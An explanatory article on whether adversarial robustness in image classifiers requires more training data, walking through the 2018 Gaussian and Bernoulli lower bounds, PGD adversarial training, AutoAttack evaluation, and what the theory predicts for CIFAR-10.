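# Does adversarial robustness require far more training data? The sample-complexity forecast and its record

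## What does it mean for a robust classifier to need more data?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct answers when someone is trying to make it fail. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, programs that learn from labelled pictures to sort new ones into a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a stop sign altered so that a vision system mistakes it for a speed sign.

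Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that in one simple statistical model a robust classifier needs many more training examples than a merely accurate one. They suggested that a shortage of training data might also be part of the reason classifiers of real images aren't robust. Most earlier work had assumed that a dataset big enough for good ordinary accuracy was also big enough for robustness.

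### Attacks and accuracy

A classifier is robust only relative to a threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker may make to the input. In most of the work on this question, the attacker may shift every pixel value by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. Digital images usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The limit is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the list of changes and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest one. Since only the largest change counts, the attacker can change every pixel by the full amount at once. The attacker is also usually assumed to know the whole model, including its weights.

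This is a narrow notion of attack. A real attacker might rotate or tint the picture, and a classifier that withstands small changes to pixel values may still fail. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, call robustness to these small changes necessary but not sufficient. The narrow notion is appealing because it is precise and because changes this small should not alter what the picture shows.

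Clean accuracy, which some papers call standard accuracy, is the percentage of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage that it still labels correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the threat model. Robust accuracy cannot be higher than clean accuracy, because the attacker can choose to leave an image unaltered.

Most of the evidence comes from one dataset, CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. Ordinary classification of these images is easy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues report 95.2% clean accuracy for a network with ordinary training. The question is whether the 50,000 images that suffice for this accuracy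 are also enough for robustness.

### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make its loss small on the training images, the loss being a number that grows as the answers get worse. Adversarial training does the same on images that the training program attacks afresh at every step. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

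Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $L$ for the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over images. In the inner maximum, an attacker picks the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss on an image the most. The trainer then looks for weights that keep the average loss low even under these changes, which is the outer minimum.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which works on a single image as follows:

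1. Start from a random point inside the allowed box around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each of the 3,072 numbers, this tells whether raising it a little would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every number one small step in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters, so all the numbers move by the same amount.
4. If a number has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, pull it back to the limit.
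5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven rounds with a step of 2 and a limit of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. The program then updates the weights on the attacked image and its correct label, as it would with an ordinary image. By the time the same image comes up again, the weights have changed and the old attack may no longer work, so the program has to attack it again. With seven attack passes for every training pass, this takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

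Training against a single large step takes less computation than training against several small ones, but it can fail. When Mądry and colleagues tried it at the larger perturbation limits, the network learned to classify the images that step produced but had no robustness against PGD, the multi-step attack. PGD does seem to be a reliable test of PGD-trained networks. When they ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that gradient-based attacks are not missing some far more damaging change.

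### Why a standard attack suite was needed

Researchers generally can't compute a network's true robust accuracy, because they would have to rule out every allowed change to every image. Instead, they report the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks they tried. This share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and it is too high when the attacks are weak.

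Published defences often appeared more robust than they were. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker, which defeats PGD without removing the adversarial examples. They broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. Adversarial training held up, with 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got around thirteen more published defences, nearly all of which had already been tested against attacks designed for them.

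Given that record, readers could not tell whether a new paper's improvement was real. Croce and Hein (2020) addressed this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to get wrong. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's outputs, because the ordinary loss can be so flat for a very confident network that its gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves an image into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients, so a defense cannot stop it by hiding them. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

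Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published models whose outputs involve no randomness. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. In one case it dropped from 66.9% to 26.9%. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell only three points, from 47.0% to 44.0%.

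RobustBench is the public leaderboard of robust image classifiers that Croce and colleagues built around AutoAttack. Its most commonly reported task is CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). The maintainers exclude some kinds of models that standard attacks cannot test reliably, such as those with random components. They also mark entries that used extra training data, which makes the leaderboard unusually useful for studying what data contributes. AutoAttack was still popular in July 2026, when *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used it and attributed its popularity to its fixed settings and mix of attacks.

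Robust accuracy measured this way is still only an upper bound. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic suite can replace an attack tailored to the defence, and Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test. AutoAttack is probably good enough for comparing networks adversarially trained on different amounts of data, because their scores do not come from hidden gradients and any remaining error should be similar across the networks.

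### The gap that prompted the question

The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of training examples needed to reach a given error on new inputs. It depends on the target error and on what counts as an error. In a hypothetical example, if a classifier needed 5,000 training images to reach 10% error on clean images and 100,000 to reach 10% error under attack, the sample-complexity gap would be 95,000 images. A single trained network is not enough to measure this gap, but it is enough to measure the robust generalization gap, which is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set.

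Schmidt and colleagues opened their paper with two such measurements. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, adversarial training gave about 90% robust accuracy on test images, and robust accuracy on the training images was not much higher. On CIFAR-10, the network fitted the training set almost perfectly even under attack. On test images its clean accuracy was about 87%, but its robust accuracy was only 47%, the best published figure at the time. The network could therefore classify new images reasonably well and resist attacks on training images, but it often failed when new images were attacked.

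This pattern pointed away from other explanations. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues had stressed the size of the network: a boundary between classes that keeps its distance from every image is more complicated than one that merely separates them, so a small network may be unable to represent it. They expected larger networks to improve on their CIFAR-10 result. But a network that gets nearly every training image right under attack is evidently big enough to fit those images, and the training procedure evidently works well enough to find the fit. The failure lies in carrying robustness over to new images, and the textbook remedy for that sort of failure is more examples. (Three of the five authors of the 2017 paper also wrote the 2018 one, so this was partly a group revising its own diagnosis.)

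A large generalization gap is weaker evidence of a data shortage than it looks. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked robust error on the test set. It fell to 43.2% partway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end, even as the loss on the training images kept shrinking. Stopping at the right moment raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 56.8% without any new images. Training too long therefore accounts for some of the 2018 shortfall but not most of it, and 56.8% is still far below what the same kind of network achieves on clean images.

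### Three claims about data

"Robustness needs more data" can mean that more data helps, that it is necessary, or that it is enough. Extra images might help even if a better training method could have made them unnecessary. They might also be necessary and still leave a classifier far from robust, if the network is too small to use them or if some of the attacked images no longer show their original class.

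The literature makes it easy to confuse what has been proven with what has been observed. The 2018 paper combines a theorem about how much data any learning method needs on an artificial distribution with experiments on particular networks trained on real images. Xiong and colleagues, who surveyed 77 papers, conclude that accurate and robust models require more samples than models that are only accurate, but warn that most of the formal results rest on quite simple synthetic distributions.

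The most modest of the claims, and the easiest to test, is that more data helps. The test is to train the same network in the same way on more images and see whether robust accuracy on the test set goes up. But networks given extra images are often also larger or trained for more steps, and a careless comparison attributes the whole improvement to the data.

Necessity is harder to establish, because it is a claim about every possible method, including those not yet invented. Establishing it takes a mathematical proof that every learning algorithm fails with fewer than some number of examples. Failed experiments are not enough, however many there are, and even a proof covers only the distributions it assumes. Experiments can count against necessity, though. If someone reached high robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 using the original 50,000 images and no other source of information, then more data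 was not necessary there, whatever holds in the artificial model. Other sources have to be excluded because a network already trained on other images, or a generator of new ones, may supply extra data indirectly.

Whether more data is enough depends on whether robust accuracy keeps rising towards clean accuracy as the number of training images grows very large, or flattens out below it. If it flattens, the robust generalization gap helps explain why. A wide gap means that the network still resists attacks on its training images much better than attacks on new ones, so more examples may still help. If the gap has closed and robust accuracy is still low, the network also fails under attack on its training images, and more images of the same kind are unlikely to fix that.

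## What did the 2018 lower bound prove?

Schmidt and colleagues proved their lower bound for an artificial distribution so simple that one training example gives good clean accuracy. To get good robust accuracy on the same distribution, any algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates in the input.

### The Gaussian model

The distribution has two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. An input is a list of $d$ numbers, which stand in for pixel values. A vector $\theta$, also of $d$ numbers, marks the centre of the positive class, and $-\theta$ marks the centre of the negative class. To produce an example, flip a fair coin for the label and add random noise to the centre of that class:

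$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

Here $g$ is a list of $d$ independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The data form two round clouds on opposite sides of the origin. The learner sees labelled examples but not $\theta$.

The vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical entry is about 1 in size. The noise $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$, which is 10 when there are 10,000 coordinates. The noise in any one coordinate can therefore be several times larger than the signal, which makes a single coordinate almost useless for identifying the class. All the coordinates together are far more informative, because each centre lies $\sqrt{d} = 100$ away from the midpoint along the line through the two centres, while the noise along that line is still only $\sigma$.

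A linear classifier uses this by computing a weighted sum of the coordinates, $w \cdot x$, and outputting its sign. The best weights for clean accuracy are $\theta$ itself, so learning means estimating $\theta$.

### One example or many

Suppose the learner gets one example and uses $w = yx$ as its weights, which equal $\theta$ plus noise. Schmidt and colleagues proved that if $\sigma$ is at most a certain constant times $d^{1/4}$, this classifier very probably has at most 1% error on clean inputs. Each weight is a very inaccurate estimate of the corresponding entry of $\theta$, but the errors mostly cancel when the classifier sums over all the coordinates.

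With $n$ examples, the learner can classify with the label-weighted sample mean, $w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$. Averaging reduces the noise in each weight from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If an attacker can change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ between $\frac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\frac14$, this classifier has at most 1% robust error with high probability once $n$ reaches a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. For smaller $\varepsilon$, a single example is also enough for robustness.

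The main theorem is a lower bound that applies to any learning algorithm. Suppose each entry of $\theta$ is drawn from the standard normal distribution and the algorithm receives $n$ examples. If $n$ is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, the expected robust error is at least $\frac12(1 - 1/d)$. A classifier that always gives the same answer has exactly 50% robust error, since no attack can change its answer. Below the threshold, the training data are therefore practically useless against this attacker, even though one example was enough for clean accuracy.

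Together, the upper and lower bounds confine the number of examples needed for robustness to a narrow range, with constants $c$ and $c'$:

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

If the number of coordinates grows a hundredfold while $\varepsilon$ stays the same, clean accuracy still takes one example, but robust accuracy takes roughly ten times as many as before. The factor of $\log d$ between the upper and lower bounds comes from the 2018 proof, which counts only the cases where the attacker can make the two classes exactly alike and omits those where the attack brings them close enough for the noise to cause errors. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) removed this gap in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* by computing the exact minimum robust error of any learning rule in this model.

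### A worked example with 10,000 coordinates

For linear classifiers, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, wrote both kinds of error in closed form. Let $Q(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal draw exceeds $t$. Then

$$\text{standard error} = Q\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot w}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right), \qquad \text{robust error} = Q\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot w - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

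where $\|w\|_2$ is the ordinary length of $w$ and $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Both formulas come from the score $y\,(w \cdot x)$, which is positive when the classifier is right. Over random inputs the score is normal, with mean $\theta\cdot w$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$. The attacker's best move is to shift every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, and this lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$.

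Take $d = 10{,}000$, $\sigma = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, and let every entry of $\theta$ equal 1. The learner doesn't know this and uses the label-weighted sample mean. With a single example, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Each weight is 1 plus noise of standard deviation 6.
2. The mean score $\theta\cdot w$ is the sum of the weights, about 10,000.
3. The average squared weight is $1 + 36 = 37$, so $\|w\|_2 \approx \sqrt{370{,}000} \approx 608$, and the standard deviation of the score is $6 \times 608 \approx 3{,}650$.
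4. On clean inputs, the mean score lies $10{,}000/3{,}650 \approx 2.74$ standard deviations above zero. The standard error is $Q(2.74)$, or 0.3%.
5. A normal variable with mean 1 and standard deviation 6 has an average absolute value of about 4.85. So $\|w\|_1 \approx 48{,}500$, and the attacker can lower any score by a quarter of that, about 12,130.
6. Under attack, the mean score is about $-2{,}130$, or $-0.58$ standard deviations. The robust error is $Q(-0.58)$, or 72%.

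The same steps with more examples give:

| Examples | Mean score | Loss to the attack | Standard deviation of the score | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 12,130 | 3,650 | 0.3% | 72% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 8,700 | 2,620 | 0.007% | 31% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 7,200 | 2,160 | below 0.001% | 10% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 5,720 | 1,720 | below 0.001% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 4,300 | 1,290 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

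These figures use the typical values of the sums. The luck of the draw moves the 72% by five or six points either way.

Noise in the weights does far more damage under attack than on clean inputs. On clean inputs, the noise in one weight tends to cancel the noise in another, but under attack nothing cancels because the attacker gains from the size of every weight, whatever its sign. With one training example, most of that size is noise, so the attacker can exploit thousands of coordinates that carry hardly any information about the class. More examples shrink the noisy part of the weights. With perfect weights, $w = \theta$, the attack would remove only 2,500 of the 10,000.

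Since $\|w\|_1$ is at most $\sqrt{d}\,\|w\|_2$, the mean score stays positive under attack once $n$ exceeds roughly $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(1-\varepsilon^2)$, which is 2.4 here. This threshold grows as $\sqrt{d}$ because $\sigma^2$ is of order $\sqrt{d}$. The gap here is modest, at one example against five for 1% error, but it widens as $d$ grows. With a hundred million coordinates and $\sigma = 60$, one example still gives a standard error of 0.3%, while the sample mean needs about 170 examples for a robust error of 1%.

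A robust error of 72% from one example is worse than always giving the same answer, and a better learner can improve on it. Bhagoji and colleagues observe that an attacker can cancel the signal in any coordinate where the entry of $\theta$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, so a robust classifier should ignore such coordinates. The learner has to estimate which ones they are. If the entries of $\theta$ were standard normal draws, the best estimate of an entry from one noisy reading would be the reading divided by 37, which exceeds 0.25 in size only when the reading exceeds 9.25 in size. Suppose the learner sets every smaller reading to zero, which discards about 87% of the coordinates, and moves the others 9.25 closer to zero. By the same formulas, robust error in the example falls from 72% to about 30%, while standard error rises from 0.3% to 5%. The sample mean's failure therefore doesn't prove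 that other learners fail, and a lower bound needs an argument that covers all of them.

### Why no algorithm can do better

The proof in Schmidt and colleagues' appendix turns on how little a few examples reveal about $\theta$.

1. Fix the training examples and ask what they leave unknown. Since the entries of $\theta$ were standard normal draws, Bayes' rule gives their distribution after $n$ examples. It is again normal. Its centre is $m = \frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the label-weighted sample mean, and its variance in each coordinate is $\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+n}$.
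2. Work out what a new input looks like to someone who knows only the training examples. A positive input is normal with centre $m$. A negative input is normal with centre $-m$ and exactly the same spread. The two classes differ only by a shift.
3. Let the attacker subtract $m$ from every positive input and add $m$ to every negative one. Both classes now have the same distribution, centred on zero.
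4. Take any classifier that someone has trained on these examples. It answers "positive" on some fraction $p$ of that common distribution and "negative" on the rest. So it is wrong on a fraction $p$ of the negative inputs and $1-p$ of the positive ones. The average is one half, whatever $p$ is.
5. Check that the attack is legal. The threat model allows it if no entry of $m$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size. Over random draws of $\theta$ and the examples, each entry of $m$ is normal with variance $\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}$. The largest of $d$ standard normal draws stays below $2\sqrt{2\log d}$ with probability at least $1-1/d$. So the attack is legal with at least that probability whenever

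$$n \le \frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\log d}$$

Setting $\sigma^2$ to order $\sqrt{d}$ gives the theorem. More data defeats this attack because $m$ grows towards $\theta$. After a few examples, every entry of $m is tiny and the attacker can cancel them all, but after many examples the typical entry is close to 1 in size, which is more than the attacker may change.

Subtracting $m$ leaves the classifier no better than chance, averaged over all the values of $\theta$ that fit the training examples, because the classifier was built from those examples alone. The two classes still differ after the subtraction, since their true centres are $\theta$ and $-\theta$, and someone who knew $\theta$ could tell them apart.

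The bound holds for any learning algorithm because step 4 uses only the fact that the classifier divides the possible inputs into two sets. The classifier could be a linear rule or an enormous neural network, and the algorithm that produced it could have unlimited computing time. The examples contain too little information about $\theta$, and no computation on them can add more.

The attacker here, unlike a PGD attacker, calculates one fixed perturbation per class from the training set, without looking at the classifier. The same perturbation therefore works, on average, against every classifier trained on those examples. Researchers had already noticed that adversarial examples made for one neural network often fool another, and one possible explanation is that models trained on the same data lack the same information. Shifting a whole class by a fixed vector is also the same as moving its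 centre, so the lower bound holds even if nobody tampers with individual inputs, provided that the class centres may have moved by up to $\varepsilon$ per coordinate between training and testing.

### What the theorem assumes

The bound is an average over all the values that $\theta$ might take, so for every algorithm there is at least one $\theta$ on which it does this badly. The algorithm may still do well on the $\theta$ in a particular problem. In the worked example, a program that always used a weight of 1 for every coordinate would have almost no robust error without seeing any data. Schmidt and colleagues note that an algorithm with built-in knowledge of the right $\theta$ could escape the bound, and that the design of an image network already contains some knowledge of this kind.

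The size of the noise matters just as much. If $\sigma$ stayed fixed while $d$ grew, the lower bound would soon fall below one example and rule out nothing. If $\sigma$ were much larger than $d^{1/4}$, ordinary learning would also need many examples, and the gap would narrow. Carmon and colleagues choose the noise so that ordinary learning takes about $n_0$ examples instead of one. Robust learning then takes more examples by a factor of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$, which is large only when $d$ is much greater than $n_0/\varepsilon^4$. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and $n_0 = 1{,}000$, the factor reaches 1 at 256,000 coordinates. The 2018 paper studied the case where ordinary learning needs only about one example, which is where the gap is largest.

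A robust classifier does exist in this model. When $\varepsilon$ is at most one half and $d$ is large, a classifier with weights $\theta$ has almost no error, with or without an attack. For example, if the entries of $\theta$ are standard normal draws and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the attacker can erase the roughly 20% of coordinates where the entry is smaller than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, but the other 80% still carry plenty of signal. The difficulty is therefore entirely in learning a robust classifier from data, whereas other results show that on some distributions no classifier can be robust, however much data it has.

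The theorem also assumes that the attacker is bound by the ℓ∞ limit. In the worked example, 10,000 changes of 0.25 add up to a displacement of length 25, about four times the noise in any one direction. The data are simplified too. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) points out that the 2018 analysis assumes equal noise in every direction, a large separation between the classes and an upper limit on the noise. It derives optimal bounds with fewer restrictions. According to *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020), these later bounds cover attacks measured in any norm. The Gaussian shape matters too, because Schmidt and colleagues found that in a second model, with binary inputs, a simple non-linear step restores robustness from a single example.

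The theorem gives a rate of growth, not a usable count of examples. The main statements leave the constants unspecified, and those in the appendix are very loose. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the upper bound guarantees 1% robust error with 400 examples only if $\sigma$ is at most about 0.31. In the worked example, the noise was almost twenty times larger, at $\sigma = 6$, and five examples were enough. At that noise level, the lower bound applies to at most 0.03 of an example, so it excludes nothing. Even with a hundred million coordinates and $\sigma = 60$, it rules out success only for a learner with a single example. The loose constants don't weaken the claim that the requirement grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, but nobody can use them to calculate how many more images CIFAR-10 would need.

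## What did the argument predict about real image datasets?

Schmidt and colleagues were cautious about real images. They wrote that current methods "may be unable" to reach higher robust accuracy on datasets such as CIFAR-10, because the dataset may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. (A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, applies the same small filters across the whole image.) They postulated that robust classifiers are hard to train "at least partially" because robustness requires more examples.

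The Gaussian theorem alone could not support even a limited prediction about real image datasets, because photographs do not form two round clusters. The paper therefore added a second artificial distribution, to explain why robustness was so much easier to achieve on MNIST, and reported experiments on three image datasets.

### Binary pixels and the success on MNIST

The best MNIST networks of the time had about 90% robust accuracy against an attacker who could change every pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. That limit is almost ten times the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10, where networks stayed below 50%. The two datasets are about the same size, so if robustness always required far more data, MNIST networks should have had low robust accuracy too.

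In the second distribution, the Bernoulli model, every coordinate of an input is either +1 or −1, like a pixel that is either white or black. The positive class has a hidden pattern $\theta$ of $d$ such values, and the negative class has the opposite pattern. Each example is a copy of a randomly chosen class's pattern, with each coordinate flipped independently with probability $\frac12 - \tau$. Because $\tau$ is small, of order $d^{-1/4}$, a single coordinate is only slightly more likely than not to match its class. As in the Gaussian model, one example is enough for good clean accuracy.

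Linear classifiers again need more data for robustness. Their expected robust error stays close to one half as long as

$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2 d}{\log d}$$

for some constant $c$. This looks worse than the $\sqrt{d}$ of the Gaussian model, but a linear classifier can only withstand changes of order $\tau$ here. (Above $3\tau$, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, whatever its training data.) When $\varepsilon$ is of order $d^{-1/4}$, $\varepsilon^2 d$ is of order $\sqrt{d}$, so the two models agree.

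For example, when $d = 10{,}000$ and $\tau = 0.1$, each coordinate matches its class 60% of the time. A linear classifier that uses one labelled example as its weights gives new inputs an average score of about 400, with a standard deviation of about 98, so its clean error is about 0.002%. An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to 0.1 can lower the score by 0.1 for each of the 10,000 weights, or 1,000 in all, which makes the classifier get nearly every input wrong. Using the average of five examples as weights still leaves robust error at about one half, while using ten reduces it to about 0.2%.

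The problem disappears if a non-linear step before classification replaces every positive coordinate with +1 and every negative one with −1. An attacker who can change each coordinate by less than 1 can't push it past zero, so this thresholding recovers the original input exactly. In the example, robust error with a single training point falls from nearly 100% to 0.002%, the same as clean error. Thresholding cannot do this in the Gaussian model, because coordinates there can take any value and some always lie close enough to a threshold for the attacker to push them across.

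The thresholding result is mathematically a bit trivial, as one conference reviewer of the paper by Schmidt and colleagues said, but its contrast with the Gaussian model is informative. It shows that two distributions can be equally easy to learn on clean inputs and yet differ by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$ in the data they require for robustness.

MNIST resembles the Bernoulli model because most of its pixels are almost fully black or white. An attacker who can change a white pixel by at most 0.3 leaves it at 0.7 or more, well above a threshold of 0.5. Schmidt and colleagues conjectured that many of the successful MNIST defences rely on thresholding. As evidence, they noted that adversarially trained MNIST networks had learned thresholding filters on their own.

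Another reviewer was not fully convinced, because the Bernoulli model treats pixels as independent once the class is known, whereas the relations between pixels are presumably what makes a digit recognisable. The reviewer also noted that rounding pixels to a few fixed values had not made networks more robust on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. But the theory gives no reason to expect rounding to help on photographs, where many pixels lie near the boundary between two rounded values and a small attack moves them across it.

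Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) tested the explanation more directly in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. They blurred MNIST digits to make the pixels less binary and pushed CIFAR-10 pixels towards the extremes to make them more binary, while keeping the pictures recognisable. They then trained new networks on each version and tested them on that same version. The clean accuracy of normally trained networks stayed about the same across versions, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks changed a great deal.

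In a separate test using a training method with a mathematical guarantee, rounding MNIST pixels to pure black or white cut robust error from 37.7% to 3.0%. This is good evidence that binary pixels make MNIST easier. But gradual changes to the pixels also had large effects, and Ding and colleagues concluded that the contrast between binary and Gaussian data may not be the essential reason for the difference between datasets. They examined several other explanations, including sample complexity, but reached no definitive answer.

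### What happened with smaller training sets

Schmidt and colleagues measured how robust accuracy depends on the amount of data by training networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. SVHN, a collection of digits from photographs of house numbers, has more than 600,000 training images and was the only one of the three large enough to test what happens when data is plentiful. Every subset had the same balance of classes, and each larger subset contained all the smaller ones.

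| Dataset | Attack limits at test time | PGD steps in training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 of the brightness range | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0, 2, 4 and 8 on the 0-to-255 scale | 10 |
| SVHN | 0, 1, 2 and 4 on the 0-to-255 scale | 10 |

For each subset size and test limit (a limit of 0 means clean accuracy), Schmidt and colleagues trained networks of different sizes against attacks of different strengths and plotted only the best result. They always tested with 20 steps of PGD. The best clean accuracy usually came from ordinary training, and the best robust accuracy nearly always came from training against the strongest attack, so the clean and robust curves mostly describe different networks. Schmidt and colleagues chose this method to learn about the datasets rather than about any one network, but the curves can only show what the methods they tried could achieve.

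On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more images than reaching it on clean inputs. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If classification under attack is simply harder, robust accuracy will be lower than clean accuracy at every training set size, so any given accuracy will take more images to reach, even if more data will soon stop improving robust accuracy altogether.

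The SVHN curves are more informative because clean accuracy reached its maximum with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. Between those two points, extra images improved robustness but not ordinary classification. However, the strongest attack used on SVHN was only half as large as the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and digits are easier to tell apart than cats and dogs. CIFAR-10 had too few images to show how its robust accuracy would change with more data.

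Schmidt and colleagues also tested the Bernoulli explanation on real digits by replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed filters. One outputs zero for any pixel darker than a set level, and the other outputs zero for any pixel that is nearly white. The first filter therefore still outputs zero for a black pixel that an attacker has brightened slightly. With this layer, the network needed far fewer images to become robust. Without any adversarial training, it came close to the best published robustness against attacks of 0.1.

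The original network could have learned the same filters, and fixing them only reduced what it could represent. The improvement must therefore have come from giving the network a fact about the data that it would otherwise have had to learn from examples. On CIFAR-10 the same change made no significant difference, as one would expect from the theory for images whose pixels take the full range of values.

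### Five predictions and what would count against them

The 2018 paper has no list of predictions, but its theorems, experiments and discussion imply at least five.

1. **CIFAR-10 is too small for the methods of 2018 to get much above 47% robust accuracy.** A standard convolutional network that came close to its clean accuracy under attack, after adversarial training on the original 50,000 images alone, would count against this. The 56.8% that Rice and colleagues got by stopping training early already counts against it a little. So would a large supply of new images that left robust accuracy where it was, because the shortage of data would then be the wrong diagnosis.

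2. **Adding data raises robust accuracy after clean accuracy has levelled off.** If both stopped rising at about the same number of images on most datasets, SVHN would look like an exception. A robust curve that rose for longer and then flattened far below clean accuracy would not refute the prediction, since the claim was only that data is part of the problem.

3. **The size of the gap depends on the distribution.** Datasets with very different pixel values but the same gap would count against this. Ding and colleagues' results favour it, though their main comparisons were of robust accuracy and not of the number of images needed to reach it.

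4. **Where the lower bound applies, no change of algorithm or architecture removes the need for data.** For the Gaussian model this is a theorem, and only an error in the proof could overturn it. For photographs, the question is whether the bound applies. A large improvement from a better algorithm, with the same images and no outside information, would suggest that it doesn't.

5. **Prior knowledge built into the learner can reduce the need for data.** The MNIST filters are one success. The failure of the same filters on CIFAR-10 hardly counts against the prediction, because a threshold is the wrong knowledge for photographs. Repeated failures with knowledge that does fit photographs would count for more.

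Schmidt and colleagues gave two reasons why robust learning might need less data than the bound implies. The noise in real images might be much smaller than in the Gaussian model, which would make robust classification easier. Or the learner might have prior information about the right $\theta$, as image networks to some extent already do. They noted that researchers usually prefer not to build their own assumptions into a network, and suggested that this preference may make networks less robust.

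These exceptions make the forecast hard to refute. If someone raises robust accuracy without new images, a defender of the 2018 argument can always say that the new method must contain prior knowledge. To test the forecast fairly, we have to check whether the method encodes a fact about images. The MNIST filters encode one, but early stopping doesn't, since it would work the same way on any kind of data. Its gain is therefore evidence against the view that the 2018 methods had reached the limit of what 50,000 images allow.

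### Why 55 is not a forecast

The theorem doesn't support a specific estimate of how many more images a robust CIFAR-10 classifier needs than an accurate one. That includes the estimate of 55 times as many, or about 2.8 million instead of 50,000, which comes from taking the square root of 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image.

One obstacle is that the constants in the bounds are loose. For $d = 3{,}072$, the dimension of CIFAR-10, and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the upper bound in the appendix of Schmidt and colleagues' paper is 222 examples when the noise is low, and the lower bound is only 0.05 of an example even when $\sigma$ is $d^{1/4}$, about 7.4. So the explicit bounds do not establish any gap at this dimension.

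The factor of $\sqrt{d}$ also compares robust learning with a clean task that takes one example, which is wrong for CIFAR-10 because learning to recognise ten kinds of object takes more than one photograph. If the clean task took 5,000 examples, with 3,072 coordinates and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the factor that Carmon and colleagues derived for harder clean tasks would be only about 0.05. Taken literally, the model would then give no reason to expect a gap there.

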